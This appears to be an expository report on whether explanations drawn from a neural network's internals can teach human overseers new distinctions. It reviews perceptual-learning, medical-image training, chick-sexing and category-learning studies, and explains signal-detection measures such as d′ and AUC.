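# Can explanations of a model's internals teach human overseers to make new distinctions?

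## What would count as an explanation teaching someone a new distinction?

Artificial neural networks learn to sort things into categories from examples, without a programmer writing the rule. Mostly they learn categories that people already have, such as spam and ordinary mail. Some have learned categories that people cannot recognize, and there is now a small body of research on whether a person can learn such a category from the network.

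Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists widely believe to be almost impossible by eye. On X-rays the networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the team looked for the cue, body-mass index alone gave a score of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. The networks usually did almost as well with a ninth of the picture as with the whole, and they kept working on pictures filtered until no anatomy was discernible. No feature that the team could name explained the result. Gichoya and colleagues regard this as an enormous risk for medical AI. If race sways a diagnostic model, a radiologist who checks its work against the same X-ray cannot see what swayed it.

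That radiologist is an overseer, a person who judges whether a model's outputs or behaviour are acceptable. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising models on tasks that people cannot judge well by themselves. One possible method is to improve the overseer by extracting the distinction from the model and teaching it to them.

Such teaching draws on the model's internals, which are its weights (the numbers set during training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a particular input). The activations of one layer form a long list, which can be treated as a point in a space of many dimensions. A concept vector is a direction in that space that tracks whether some property is present. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe the usual way to find one. A researcher collects images that show the property,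 such as stripes, and images that don't, records the activations for both sets, and fits a flat boundary between them. The concept vector is perpendicular to that boundary. To test whether the property affects how the model classifies zebras, the researcher shifts the activations for zebra images slightly along the vector, counts how often the zebra score rises, and compares that count with the counts for vectors built from random images. A concept-based explanation describes the model's behaviour in terms of such properties, shown by examples, images or words.

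The method needs images that somebody has already sorted. Hospital records can supply labels for race that no radiologist could, but there are no records for many of the things a model might represent. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) therefore searched for concept vectors without human labels, inside AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess better than any person. They write M for what the machine represents and H for what humans represent. They complain that most research on explaining models has tried to fit M into its overlap with H, whereas they are interested in the remainder, M − H.

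They also define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. People show that they have a concept by using it, as a person who has grasped "beak" can use beaks to pick out birds. By that standard, an explanation can be completely accurate about the model, and even feel illuminating, without teaching anyone anything.

### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

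When a study reports that explanations "helped" people, "helped" may mean that they made better decisions while the AI was assisting them, that they became better at predicting the AI's answers, or that they could afterwards make the distinction correctly on new cases without the AI's help. Only the third outcome amounts to learning a new distinction, and the other two can occur without it.

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, found that people made better decisions with an AI's help but did not learn from it. In their first experiment, 251 people chose which of two meals had more of a given nutrient. On some questions, a simulated AI recommended an answer, always the right one, and gave a reason, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. The researchers scored improvement on a scale where 0 is no change from the pre-test and 1 is a rise to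 a perfect score. With the recommendation and reason on the screen, people improved by 0.34 on average, about twice as much as without AI help. On later questions about the same nutritional facts, without the AI, they improved by 0.21 from the pre-test. This was not statistically significantly different from the 0.19 improvement on questions where people had received no explanation, only the words "Correct" or "Not quite".

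An explanation can also help people predict what a network will do without teaching them a new distinction. Yeh and colleagues describe an experiment that used captioned pictures, such as a cab with the word "cab" printed underneath. One network relied on the caption and another on the object, and 50 people had to work out which was which. Only 52% got it right when given saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most affected the output. Nearly everyone got it right when given scores for the importance of each concept. This is a success for concept-based explanation, but people learned a fact about the networks rather than a new distinction, because they could all tell a cab from a caption before the study began.

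Predicting a model's answers can also look like skill at the task, because a good model is usually right. Suppose a model classifies 80% of cases correctly, and a trainee learns to match its answer 90% of the time, with the mismatches spread evenly over its right and wrong answers. The trainee will be correct on 74% of cases, mostly by imitation, and will repeat most of the model's mistakes. Because an overseer's job includes catching those mistakes, the trainee must be scored against the truth about each case, from a biopsy or a patient's record, and not against the model's answer. Sometimes no such record exists. Schut and colleagues scored chess grandmasters by whether their moves agreed with AlphaZero's. This is defensible in chess, where the program plays much better than any human, but harder to defend where nobody knows how often the model is wrong.

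### A test that could settle it

The test should begin with a pre-test in which people sort items without help or feedback, to rule out that they could already make the distinction. Pre-test scores are better evidence of this than a profession's belief that the distinction can't be seen, because nobody in the profession may have tried. The pre-test also shows whether the groups being compared started with equal skill, which random assignment makes likely but does not guarantee.

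In the training phase, one group studies the explanations. These might be prototypes (examples chosen because they express the concept strongly), pairs of images altered just enough to change category, or a written description. The group usually gets some practice too. All participants should spend the same time and see the same number of items, because otherwise a better score may only reflect extra practice.

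The trainee then takes an unaided test on new items, with no model output or explanation on view. Removing the AI rules out reliance on it, and using new items rules out memory for particular pictures. A second scan of the same patient doesn't count as a new item, because the trainee may recognise the patient. If every picture comes from one hospital, the trainee may also have learned something about that hospital's equipment. Gichoya and colleagues guarded against this in their networks by testing them on entirely different datasets from the training ones, and an experimenter can do the same with people. The test should also withhold feedback, because feedback would train the trainee further.

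The most important comparison is with a labelled-examples control, a group that studies the same items with the correct labels but no explanations. People can learn a lot from labelled examples alone, so if both groups improve equally, the explanations added nothing. Comparing against a group that gets no training is not enough, because the labels rather than the explanations could have caused any difference.

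Gajos and Mamykina's experiment includes a small version of this comparison. Some questions came with feedback on the answer, and others came with the same feedback plus an explanation. People gained clearly more with the explanation (0.33) than without it (0.19). But a fact about avocados can be stated in a sentence, and people had only one practice question on each fact. A control group that had studied hundreds of labelled X-rays would be much harder to outperform.

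Last, retesting people days or weeks later, again on new items, rules out the possibility that they only held a rule in mind for a few minutes. Gajos and Mamykina acknowledge that they measured only immediate learning; the median paid participant finished the study in six minutes. A skill that fades by the following week is of little value to an overseer who is supposed to use the distinction at work.

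Someone who passes every part of this test and outscores the control group has learned the distinction with help from the explanation. They may not be using the same cue as the model, though, because an image can contain many overlapping traces of a category, as the X-rays seem to.

### Measuring how well people tell two categories apart

Experimenters report their results in several formats, and the percentages can't be compared directly. The common measure is sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". It comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that each item leaves an impression of some strength on the observer. Items from one category leave stronger impressions on average, but impressions vary within each category, so the two categories form overlapping bell curves. d′ is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. When d′ is 0, the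 curves coincide and the observer can only guess.

Percentages can mislead because people also differ in how readily they say yes. A cautious radiologist who rarely calls a scan abnormal will raise few false alarms and miss many tumours, while a jumpy one will do the opposite, and both may have the same eye. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, set out how d′ removes this bias when people judge one item at a time:

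d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Being more willing to say yes raises both rates but doesn't change the difference between their z values.

A paired-choice test deals with the problem differently. It shows one item from each category and asks which is which, so a general inclination to say yes has nothing to act on. Laboratories tend to prefer it for that reason, although Lesmes and colleagues point out a cost: for the same number of trials, estimates of detection thresholds from single-item tests vary only a quarter to a half as much. The conversion to d′ also changes. The observer now compares two impressions, each with its own random variation, and is right when the impression from the correct item is the stronger. The difference between the impressions averages d′, but its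 standard deviation is √2, because the two sources of variation add up. Hence:

d′ = √2 · z(proportion correct)

Take an invented trainee who gets 55 of 100 pairs right before training and 70 of 100 afterwards. Since z(0.55) is about 0.126 and z(0.70) about 0.524, her d′ has gone from 0.18 to 0.74. (A guesser's score on 100 pairs has a standard deviation of five points, so the 55 could easily be luck. The 70 could not.)

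If she now labels the images one at a time, with half from each category and no bias towards either answer, she will score only about 64%, because she no longer has a second image to compare with the first. If she is also cautious, and raises false alarms on just 10% of the negatives, she will catch about 29% of the positives and her score will fall to 60%. Her ability to tell the categories apart has not changed, and her d′ is 0.74 throughout. This matters for oversight because working overseers seldom get pairs. They see one scan or one model output, with no guarantee that exactly one in two is bad.

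| Paired-choice accuracy | d′ | Accuracy on single items, without bias |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 55% | 0.18 | 54% |
| 60% | 0.36 | 57% |
| 70% | 0.74 | 64% |
| 80% | 1.19 | 72% |
| 90% | 1.81 | 82% |
| 97% | 2.66 | 91% |

These conversions assume bell curves of equal width, which real impressions may not follow exactly.

Papers on models usually report a different number, the AUC, on which the race-detecting networks scored above 0.9. AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the cut-off for saying yes moves from strict to lax. The area is the chance that the model ranks a random positive above a random negative. *A Generalized ideal observer model for decoding sensory neural responses* (2013) gives the derivation. If a negative item's score is used as the cut-off, the hit rate is the chance that a random positive scores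 above it. Averaging this chance over all the negatives gives the area under the curve.

AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive above a random negative, which is the same task a person does in a paired-choice test. An AUC of 0.70 and a paired-choice score of 70% therefore describe the same performance, and this equivalence does not depend on the bell curves. Comparing a model's accuracy on single images with people's accuracy on pairs makes people look better relative to the model than they are, since by the table a model at 64% and a person at 70% may be equally sensitive. Comparing the model's AUC with people's paired-choice score is fair, provided that the images are of similar difficulty. For example, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023), ophthalmologists asked to pick the male eye from a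 male and a female retina were right 51.6% of the time before any training, while the best network on such photographs has an AUC of 0.97.

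## How do people learn to see differences they could not see before?

An ophthalmologist who can't tell a male retina from a female one has a d′ close to 0. People in that position often improve with practice. Psychologists call this improvement perceptual learning when it lasts, and they studied it long before people tried to learn from neural networks.

The American psychologist Eleanor Gibson published an early theory of perceptual learning in papers based on her 1938 dissertation. According to the National Academy of Sciences (2024), she held that this learning is permanent and requires no outside reinforcement. In 1955 she and James Gibson asked what changes in the learner. They thought that the learner comes to extract information that was already in the stimulus but had gone unused, and they called this differentiation. The popular view was that past experience adds memories and inferences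 to the bare sensations. In the Gibsons' experiment, adults and children practised identifying scribbled coils that differed in how many turns they had, how stretched they were and which way they faced. Goldstone (1998) recounts in *Perceptual Learning* that people got better at telling the scribbles apart although nobody told them whether they were right.

If the Gibsons were right, ophthalmologists might be able to learn to tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph. A network can already predict it, and the information it uses is in the same photograph the ophthalmologist sees.

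Goldstone's review distinguishes four mechanisms. In one, attention weighting, people come to rely more on the features that matter for a task and less on the others. He had people learn to sort squares by one property while a second, irrelevant property also varied. Afterwards they were better at telling apart squares that differed in the relevant property, especially if the squares belonged to different categories.

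Imprinting means that people store particular examples, or pieces of them, and recognise later cases by their similarity to these. Doctors find a skin disorder easier to diagnose when it resembles a case they have seen before, even if the resemblance is medically irrelevant. A trainee who has only imprinted on the training pictures will seem skilled when tested on similar pictures but will do worse on different ones.

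Goldstone uses the Gibsons' word "differentiation" more narrowly than they did, to mean learning to separate things that once seemed the same. Parents learn to tell their identical twins apart, for example, and poultry sorters learn to tell male chicks from female ones. People can learn such distinctions from exposure alone, but they usually learn faster when the items have different labels. Varied examples slow the training down but improve performance on new items. Japanese speakers, for instance, can learn to hear the difference between English "r" and "l", but apparently they learned to hear it in new words only when the training used natural words, many different speakers and immediate feedback.

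In unitization, the opposite process, people fuse parts that keep occurring together into a single unit. Turning a picture upside down hurts face recognition much more than recognition of most objects, presumably because people see a face as a whole. Dog experts have the same trouble recognizing upside-down dogs.

Practice doesn't always work. In one experiment that Goldstone describes, people searched for a letter defined by its colour and shape together, and after 1,664 trials the other letters still distracted them about as much as at the start. In another, people searched for a particular combination of line segments and became five times faster. So some combinations of features are much harder to learn than others, even when the tasks are logically the same.

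### The reweighting account

Perceptual learning can be very specific. People who practise spotting a tiny offset between two horizontal lines often do no better with vertical lines, or when the lines fall on a different part of the retina. Cells in the earliest visual areas of the brain respond to particular orientations at particular places, so many researchers inferred that practice retunes those cells. In *The Dynamics of Perceptual Learning* (2005), Petrov, Dosher and Lu proposed instead that the early cells can stay as they are, and that learning changes how much each one counts towards the decision.

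They built a model that does this. Its task is to say whether a small patch of stripes tilts 10° to the left or to the right of vertical, in an image full of visual noise. The image first passes through 35 detectors, each tuned to one of seven orientations and one of five stripe widths. Their tuning never changes. Each detector produces an activation, aᵢ, and a decision unit adds the activations up, multiplying each by a weight, wᵢ:

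u = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₃₅a₃₅ − b + random noise

The term b corrects for a drift towards giving one answer too often. The model answers "right" if u is positive and "left" if u is negative. The starting weights follow each detector's preferred tilt, so the model does better than chance from the first trial, as people do. But at the start, detectors for the wrong stripe widths, which carry only noise, have as much weight as the useful ones.

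After each answer the model receives the correct one, F, which is +0.5 for right and −0.5 for left. Every weight then moves a little:

change in wᵢ = η · aᵢ · F

Here η is a learning rate of about 0.0015. (A further term slows the change as a weight approaches its upper or lower limit.) Suppose a detector's activation averages 0.4 when the stripes tilt right and 0.2 when they tilt left. Each right-tilted trial raises its weight by 0.0003, and each left-tilted trial lowers it by 0.00015. After a thousand trials of each kind, the weight has risen by about 0.15, which is similar in size to the starting weights. If a detector responds equally to both tilts, the increases and decreases in its weight cancel out. The labels are therefore enough to separate informative detectors from uninformative ones, but this takes thousands of trials.

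Petrov and colleagues gave 13 people the same task, in eight daily sessions of 1,200 trials. Each image appeared for 75 milliseconds, and a buzz marked wrong answers. Average d′ rose from 0.89 to 1.83. The experimenters also switched the background noise between a texture that leaned left and one that leaned right. After every switch, people got worse by about 40% of their total gain, then recovered over several hundred trials. The drop was as large at the fifth switch as at the first. It should have shrunk if people were learning a separate set of weights for each background, because both sets would have improved. The constant drop fits a single set of weights that has to readjust each time, and the model reproduced the pattern.

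The measured retuning looks too small to explain gains of this size. Petrov and colleagues cite two experiments in which monkeys became at least ten times better at judging orientation. In one, the tuning of selected cells in the first visual area narrowed by about 30%, though a similar experiment failed to replicate this. In the other, tuning in a later visual area narrowed by about 13%. When Petrov and colleagues sharpened the detectors in their own model by half and froze the weights, performance improved by less than 10%, whereas people's d′ had more than doubled. Retuning may still happen. Goldstone describes monkeys whose brains devoted more space to certain sound frequencies after training on them, and Dosher (2020) allows that both processes may operate in some circumstances.

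Striped patches are very simple, which is a more serious limitation for this report's question. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that many models of perceptual learning fail to explain how people learn complex stimuli. A weighted sum can only separate two categories with a flat boundary. Deep networks can form more complicated boundaries, but Petrov and colleagues left open whether human perceptual learning can.

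The model's weights have the same geometry as a concept vector. On this account, a person learning from labels is fitting a concept vector to the signals in their own visual system. A researcher can't copy a network's vector into a person, because the network's units aren't the same as those signals. An explanation could still help people rely on the right signals sooner than they would by trial and error, though it couldn't help with a cue that the early visual system doesn't register.

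### Feedback and transfer

In the model, the correct answer matters because it sets the decision unit to the right value just before the weights change. If nobody supplies it, the same rule can use the learner's own answer. If the learner is right more often than wrong, the weights will move in the right direction on balance, and the learner should improve without feedback. Answers at chance produce no such net improvement, so a learner at that level should need to be given the correct ones. Gibson's claim that reinforcement is unnecessary would therefore hold for people who can already make the distinction a little.

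Petrov, Dosher and Lu (2006), in *Perceptual learning without feedback in non-stationary contexts*, tested this part of the model with another orientation task and changing backgrounds. Petrov reports on his *Perceptual Learning Project Page* that the results confirmed the model's predictions about feedback. People also seem to learn to read X-rays without feedback. Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, had to shorten their final test from 180 images to 80 because participants kept learning during it, even though it gave no feedback. The participants were novices, but they had scored slightly above chance before any training.

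The learner should do well on new items to the extent that they activate the same early signals as the training items and those signals still indicate the same answer. The learned weights don't help with stripes at a right angle to the old ones, because those stripes activate different detectors. A new background activates the same detectors but changes what their activity means, so the learned weights mislead the learner. Training with labels also reinforces any feature that happens to go with the answer in the training set, such as a dark rib cage in one patient's X-ray, and a small training set contains many such coincidences.

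### Training novices on medical images

The experiments that come closest to testing these ideas on complicated pictures train students to read medical images. Sha, Toh and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, chose a task that novices could not do. Before training, the average d′ of their 60 participants did not differ from 0. Over four consecutive days, participants saw 720 pairs of X-rays, with one healthy X-ray and one showing a tumour in each pair. They clicked on the one they thought was abnormal, and a red frame showed the right answer. They then clicked where they thought the tumour was, and a red outline showed its true position. The tests used single X-rays and gave no feedback.

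The four groups' average final d′ on X-rays outside the training set ranged from 0.66 to 1.01. The cleanest result comes from a group of 24 who saw each new image only once. Their d′ on new images rose from 0.08 to 0.74, and the final value is equivalent to about 64% correct for someone without bias. People also memorised some of the training pictures. One group of 12, who practised on 30 pairs, reached 1.58 on those images but only 0.88 on new ones. Practising on 60 pairs with half as many repetitions produced the same gain on new images.

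Sha and colleagues then tested people on edited X-rays to find out what they had learned. When the tumour was removed, people could still classify the X-rays they had trained on, evidently from accidental features of the background, but not new ones. They did poorly when only the tumour was visible, but well on both old and new images when they could also see a margin of tissue around it. The useful cue was therefore probably the contrast between the tumour and its surroundings. People could not detect the faintest tumours. They called 41% of the X-rays with these tumours abnormal, the same percentage as for healthy X-rays.

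Hip fractures are easier to learn to spot. Chen and colleagues recruited 142 novices, mostly undergraduates, for six experiments with between 200 and 1,280 training trials. People judged one hip at a time. If they made a mistake, they saw the image again with arrows pointing to any fracture. Accuracy generally rose with the number of trials, and showing 320 images twice worked as well as showing 640 once. People who had 248 trials on only difficult images did worse on a normal mix of images than people who had 200 trials on a normal mix.

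In the best-known result, the top five novices in an experiment, the best fifth of the students, could match the average of just five board-certified radiologists after about 1,121 images, or 52 minutes at the average viewing time. This figure is interpolated between experiments. Chen and colleagues defend using the top novices on the grounds that radiologists are also selected on merit. To guard against lucky scores, they picked the five on one half of the test and scored them on the other. The average novice still had not reached the level of first- and second-year radiology trainees after 1,280 trials. The averages also leave out nine people who never scored above 50%, on the assumption that they weren't trying, though some may have been trying and failing.

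The psychologist Philip Kellman argues that schools and medical courses neglect this kind of learning, and he has developed a teaching method based on it. His perceptual learning modules replace explanation with many short classification exercises, give immediate feedback, and adapt the sequence to the learner. Chen and colleagues describe a 2013 study of the method by Krasne, Kellman and others, in which medical students sorted 261 images of skin tissue into normal and diseased. The students spent a median of 15 minutes on the task, and their accuracy rose by about 13%. Because they were already studying medicine, they may have had concepts they could connect to the images.

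In another study that Chen and colleagues mention, undergraduates judged whether each of 100 pictures showed melanoma, and after each one were told only whether they were right. Their false-alarm rate on new pictures fell by 19%, but that could have happened just because they became less willing to call any picture melanoma, not because they got better at telling the pictures apart.

### Nine hours of labels

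With a model's unnamed concept, nobody can point to the cue, and none of these experiments posed quite that problem. *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* (Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans, 2023) came closer. Radiologists can often sense that a mammogram is abnormal after seeing it for half a second, before they have found a lesion. They can't say what they are responding to, but they do better than chance even when the image contains no lesion, as when it shows the patient's other breast or was taken years before the cancer became visible.

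Fifteen novices tried to learn to tell abnormal mammograms from normal ones using labels alone. They rated about 6,470 mammograms over roughly nine hours, split into nine sessions one to three days apart. After each rating, they learned whether they had been right and whether the mammogram was normal. The abnormal images included obvious tumours, subtle ones, and images with no visible lesion. The novices also rated 200 other mammograms before training, after it, and again 7 to 10 days later, seeing each for half a second and getting no feedback.

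Average d′ rose from 0.27 to 0.38, then fell to 0.26. For an unbiased observer, that is a change from about 55% correct to 57% and back. The difference between the three tests was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). People did become much more willing to call a mammogram abnormal. Raat and colleagues suggest that they were trying not to miss cancers, but they may simply have noticed that 60% of the training images were abnormal.

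The evidence for real learning comes from nine of the fifteen participants, whose d′ tended to rise during training. These "learners" improved their d′ on the test by 0.21, a significant gain, and they also improved on the mammograms without visible lesions. About a week later, their d′ was only 0.07 above where it had started, which was not a significant difference. The other six showed no reliable gain.

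Selecting people because they improved and then reporting that they improved risks circular reasoning. Raat and colleagues checked for this by simulating people who guess at random. "Learners" selected from this simulated group in the same way showed no gain on the test, which rules out pure guessing as the explanation. But the last training session and the test that followed took place in one sitting, so anyone who was unusually alert that day would have been more likely both to count as a learner and to score well on the test. A second experiment that identified learners first and tested them on another day would be more convincing.

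Some independent evidence suggests that this kind of learning fades. Raat and colleagues cite earlier work in which radiologists' skill at these snap judgements correlated with the number of cases they had read in the past year, but not with their years of experience. If the learning does fade without practice, Gibson was wrong to call it permanent, and an overseer who had learned a subtle distinction would need regular practice with labelled cases to keep it. Neither Sha and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues retested their students, so nobody knows how long the gains lasted.

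### What explanations have to improve on

The lung and hip experiments, often taken as evidence of what people can learn from feedback, gave learners locations as well as labels. A red outline around a tumour shows the learner where to look, much as a saliency map does, but the outline is certain to be right. Neither experiment had a group that received labels without locations, so it is unknown how much the outlines and arrows contributed.

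Results vary widely among studies that gave people only labels. Raat and colleagues found a gain of about 0.1 in d′ after thousands of trials, whereas Hegdé, by their account, trained novices to a d′ of 2.5 in about 600 trials, using mammograms with obvious abnormalities and no time limit. Most of that gap probably comes from how visible the difference was and how long people could look at it. There is therefore no standard result for labels alone that an explanation has to beat, and each new experiment needs its own control group.

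The control group also needs enough training. In the striped-patch experiment, learning had a time constant of about 3,000 trials, so people had made roughly 63% of their eventual gain by then. After 100 trials they would have made about 3% of it. Learning may be faster with medical images, as the hip experiments suggest, but an experiment that stops after a few dozen examples gives people little time to learn from labels. It might show that explanations speed up early learning, but it couldn't show that they take people further than labels eventually would.

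Explanations may be most likely to help with retention, and with people like the six who made no progress in nine hours. Raat and colleagues infer from the fading of the gains that their learners had tuned their perception rather than found a rule, because they would expect people to remember a rule. They didn't test this, and the average gain was only 0.1, so there was little to forget. But if they are right, a group taught with explanations might do no better than the labels group on the last day of training and still do better a week later.

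## Does telling people what to look for work better than showing them examples?

Nobody could tell the mammogram trainees what to look for, but when somebody can, a minute of instruction may help a lot. The best-known case is the sexing of day-old chicks. Egg producers want to remove the males as early as possible, but a rooster's comb takes a month to appear, so a professional sexer opens the chick's vent and spends about half a second looking at a pinhead-sized bump called the bead. Professionals sort about 1,000 chicks an hour and get more than 98% right. According to *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002), they often claim to have no idea how they decide.

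Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tested this with help from Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. They gave him 18 photographs and asked him to circle the part that mattered in each. Biederman had looked at the same photographs on and off for almost two decades without seeing any difference between the sexes. He and Shiffrar now noticed that the beads Carlson had circled bulged outwards in males and were flat or hollow in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch.

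They then asked 36 students and faculty members to sort the 18 photographs into males and females, without feedback. Half of these novices then spent about a minute reading an instruction sheet on how to find the bead. It described male beads as round, like a ball or a watermelon, and female beads as pointed or flat, with two pictures of each type. Everyone then sorted the photographs again in a new order. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84% among the instructed novices, which for an unbiased observer is a rise in d′ from about 0.5 to 2.0. Accuracy among the uninstructed novices went from 59% to 54%.

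Five professionals, with an average of 24 years in the job, scored only 72% on the same photographs. This understates their skill at work, because the photographs came from a catalogue of rare and difficult types and the professionals were not used to working from pictures. With a live chick they can also squeeze the bead and watch its shape change. The result therefore doesn't show that the novices could have replaced them. If the scores are weighted by how common each type is, the professionals reach 84% and the instructed novices 90%, both still well below what professionals achieve at work.

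The novices' mistakes are more informative than their average score. Before instruction, how hard novices found each photograph correlated only weakly with how hard professionals found it (0.21). Afterwards the correlation was 0.82, so the novices had probably started using the professionals' cue. An experimenter could similarly test whether a trainee has learned a model's cue, or a different one that happens to work, by checking whether the trainee and the model make mistakes on the same items.

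Biederman and Shiffrar had no control group that learned from labelled examples, so their experiment can't show that the instructions worked better than labels would have. The professionals had learned from something like labels. They sorted live birds, experts checked the results, and by their own estimates they took 2.4 months on average to reach 95% accuracy. None of them remembered seeing a simple diagram of the bead. But they also spent those months learning to handle the chicks. Biederman and Shiffrar also tested their rule on the same photographs they had used to work it out, and a rule usually fits those better than new ones.

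Biederman and Shiffrar think the rule was easy to use because it depends on a kind of shape rather than an amount. People can recognize a bulge from almost any angle, but they are slow and inaccurate at judging how curved or long something is. The professionals talked about learning "types", and one counted 45 for each sex. Biederman and Shiffrar accept that the rule isn't enough for some rare chicks, and they recommend an album of examples for the unusual types.

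### Highlighting features on rocks

Experiments on rock identification had the control group that the chick study lacked. Miyatsu, Gouravajhala and colleagues (2019), in *Feature highlighting enhances learning of a complex natural-science category*, trained people on 12 categories of rock using labelled pictures. Some people also got a short description of each category's key features. When the description was a caption under the picture, it made no difference. When the experimenters linked each part of the description to the relevant part of the picture, people did better on new rocks than those who had seen only the labelled pictures. In another experiment, they were still ahead after two days. So people needed to see where a feature was, as well as be told about it. The chick instructions likewise began with how to find the bead.

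Meagher, McDaniel and Nosofsky (2022), in *Effects of Feature Highlighting and Causal Explanations on Category Learning*, found that highlighting features did not always help people learn to classify rocks. The benefit was robust when the categories were easy to confuse and the highlighted features were highly reliable for telling them apart. Explaining to some people why the rocks have those features produced no further improvement.

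Kang, Ha and Lee's *When More Is Not Better* (2023), however, reports three experiments, also with 12 categories of rock, in which highlighting did not improve learning and sometimes impeded it. Testing people halfway through the course did help them learn both the rocks they had already studied and those still to come.

### Teaching with words or by demonstration

The rock experiments tested whether words helped people who also saw examples. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) instead compared words with demonstrations. Pairs of people played an online game in which one player, the learner, collected objects worth plus or minus one point. The objects were blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, and a hidden rule about these features set their value. A simple rule might make all blue objects worth plus one, while a harder one might do so for solid pink and hollow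 blue objects. The other player, the teacher, could see the values. After each of ten rounds, some teachers typed a message to the learner, while others replayed the round themselves as the learner watched. At the end, the learners gave the value of each of the eight possible objects.

Among the 208 pairs who finished, learners who received messages knew more than those who watched demonstrations, and their lead grew as the rules became more complex. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a rule simpler than the true one. For example, if their teacher collected mostly triangles, they might conclude that only triangles were good, and that all of them were.

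In the second experiment, with 284 pairs, words lost their advantage for teachers who could see which objects were good but not their colour, shape or fill. These teachers had to write things like "top left the top 2 are negative", which is of little use in the next round, where the objects are in different places. With the harder rule, their learners did about as badly as those who watched demonstrations. Even with the simplest rule, these pairs scored fewer points over the whole game than the demonstration pairs. The demonstrations were no worse than before, because a teacher can collect the good objects without knowing what they have in common.

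This game only roughly compares explanations with labelled examples, because most of the demonstrators simply collected as many points as they could. Examples chosen for teaching would probably have been more informative. Everyone also already had words for blue, square and hollow, so the learners had to find out which familiar features mattered but never had to see a new one. *Sharing visual teaching categories through language* (2023) summarises experiments by Arseny Moskvichev and colleagues in which words and examples worked equally well when teachers could use as much of either as they liked. Words were more reliable when the material was limited, and combining the two worked best.

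### When words get in the way

Putting an experience into words can make people worse at recognising it, an effect called verbal overshadowing. Earlier experiments had found it with faces, colours and music. In *The Misremembrance of Wines Past*, Melcher and Schooler (1996) gave 107 adults a red wine to taste and then asked them to pick it out from four wines. In between, about half spent four minutes describing the wine from memory in as much detail as possible, and the others did a crossword.

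Describing the wine lowered the scores only of people who drank red wine regularly but had little or no training in tasting it. It made no difference to the experts, most of whom had worked in the wine trade. People who rarely drank red wine did somewhat better after describing it, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Melcher and Schooler suggest that describing a taste makes people rely more on their words and less on the taste itself. On their account, this doesn't hurt experts, who describe wine well, or novices, who remember little of the taste to begin with. It hurts regular drinkers because they can taste wine better than they can describe it. Consistent with this, scores correlated with knowledge of wine terms among people who had written descriptions, and with how often people drank red wine in the crossword group, although the second correlation was weak.

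The effect disappeared when the same people repeated the task with a second wine, and the affected group had only 43 members, split between the two conditions. The effect also came from descriptions that people made up themselves. In earlier research on smells that Melcher and Schooler cite, people recognised a smell better if the experimenter had given them its correct name, and worse if the name was wrong. Verbal overshadowing is therefore a reason not to make trainees describe a subtle concept in their own words, but a much weaker reason not to give them an accurate description.

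Looking for explanations can also make it harder to learn categories that have exceptions. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013), in *The Hazards of Explanation*, had 240 people learn which of ten imaginary vehicles were called "Dax" and which "Kez". Each vehicle had its own colour and a feature that suited it to a hot or a cold climate, such as treads or light insulation. For half the people, climate predicted the name perfectly, and for the other half, two of the ten vehicles broke the pattern. After being told each vehicle's name, some people had to explain aloud why it might belong to that category, and others just said what they were thinking. When there were exceptions, 52% of the explainers failed to classify all ten vehicles correctly within 15 rounds, compared with 25% of the others. Without exceptions, the explainers were slightly faster, but the difference could have been due to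 chance.

These figures overstate the harm. The exceptions changed from round to round, so there was no better rule to find, and participants could get a perfect score only by memorising ten colours, which would not help them classify an eleventh vehicle. The explainers had learned the climate pattern better than the others and would probably have scored higher on an unaided test with new vehicles.

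The second experiment is more worrying for anyone who trains overseers, because an overseer who has learned a neat rule may keep applying it to cases it doesn't fit. In the experiment, 164 people learned which of ten individuals often gave to charity. Age and personality predicted this, again with exceptions for some participants. When there were exceptions, explaining increased errors, most clearly on the exceptions themselves. This increase persisted in the fifth and last round, after participants had been shown the right answer for each person four times.

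### Rules and combinations

The psychologists Gregory Ashby and Todd Maddox draw a distinction that might explain why words help in some of these experiments and not in others. People can say what puts something in a rule-based category. In an information-integration category, they have to weigh several properties at once, in a way that is hard to put into words. Suppose that patches of stripes vary in tilt, x, and in stripe width, y, each measured on a scale from 0 to 100:

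rule-based: category A if x > 50

information-integration: category A if x + y > 100

Anyone can follow the instruction "choose A if it's steep", but the second category has no such instruction because people don't know how to add a tilt to a width. A patch with x = 70 and y = 20 is steep but doesn't belong to A, while one with x = 40 and y = 70 belongs to A.

Ashby and Maddox argue that people learn rule-based and information-integration categories with two different systems. The first tests explicit hypotheses and can use words. The second gradually links what a person sees to the right response, relies on feedback, and can't be taught by instruction. If they are right, a description should help people learn rule-based categories but be useless for information-integration categories, or even harmful if it keeps people looking for a rule.

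Much of the evidence fits, since the shape of a chick's bead and the rules about coloured shapes are easy to state, and the taste of a wine is not. The imaginary vehicles fit less well, because the explainers could state their rule clearly but it was wrong for two vehicles in ten.

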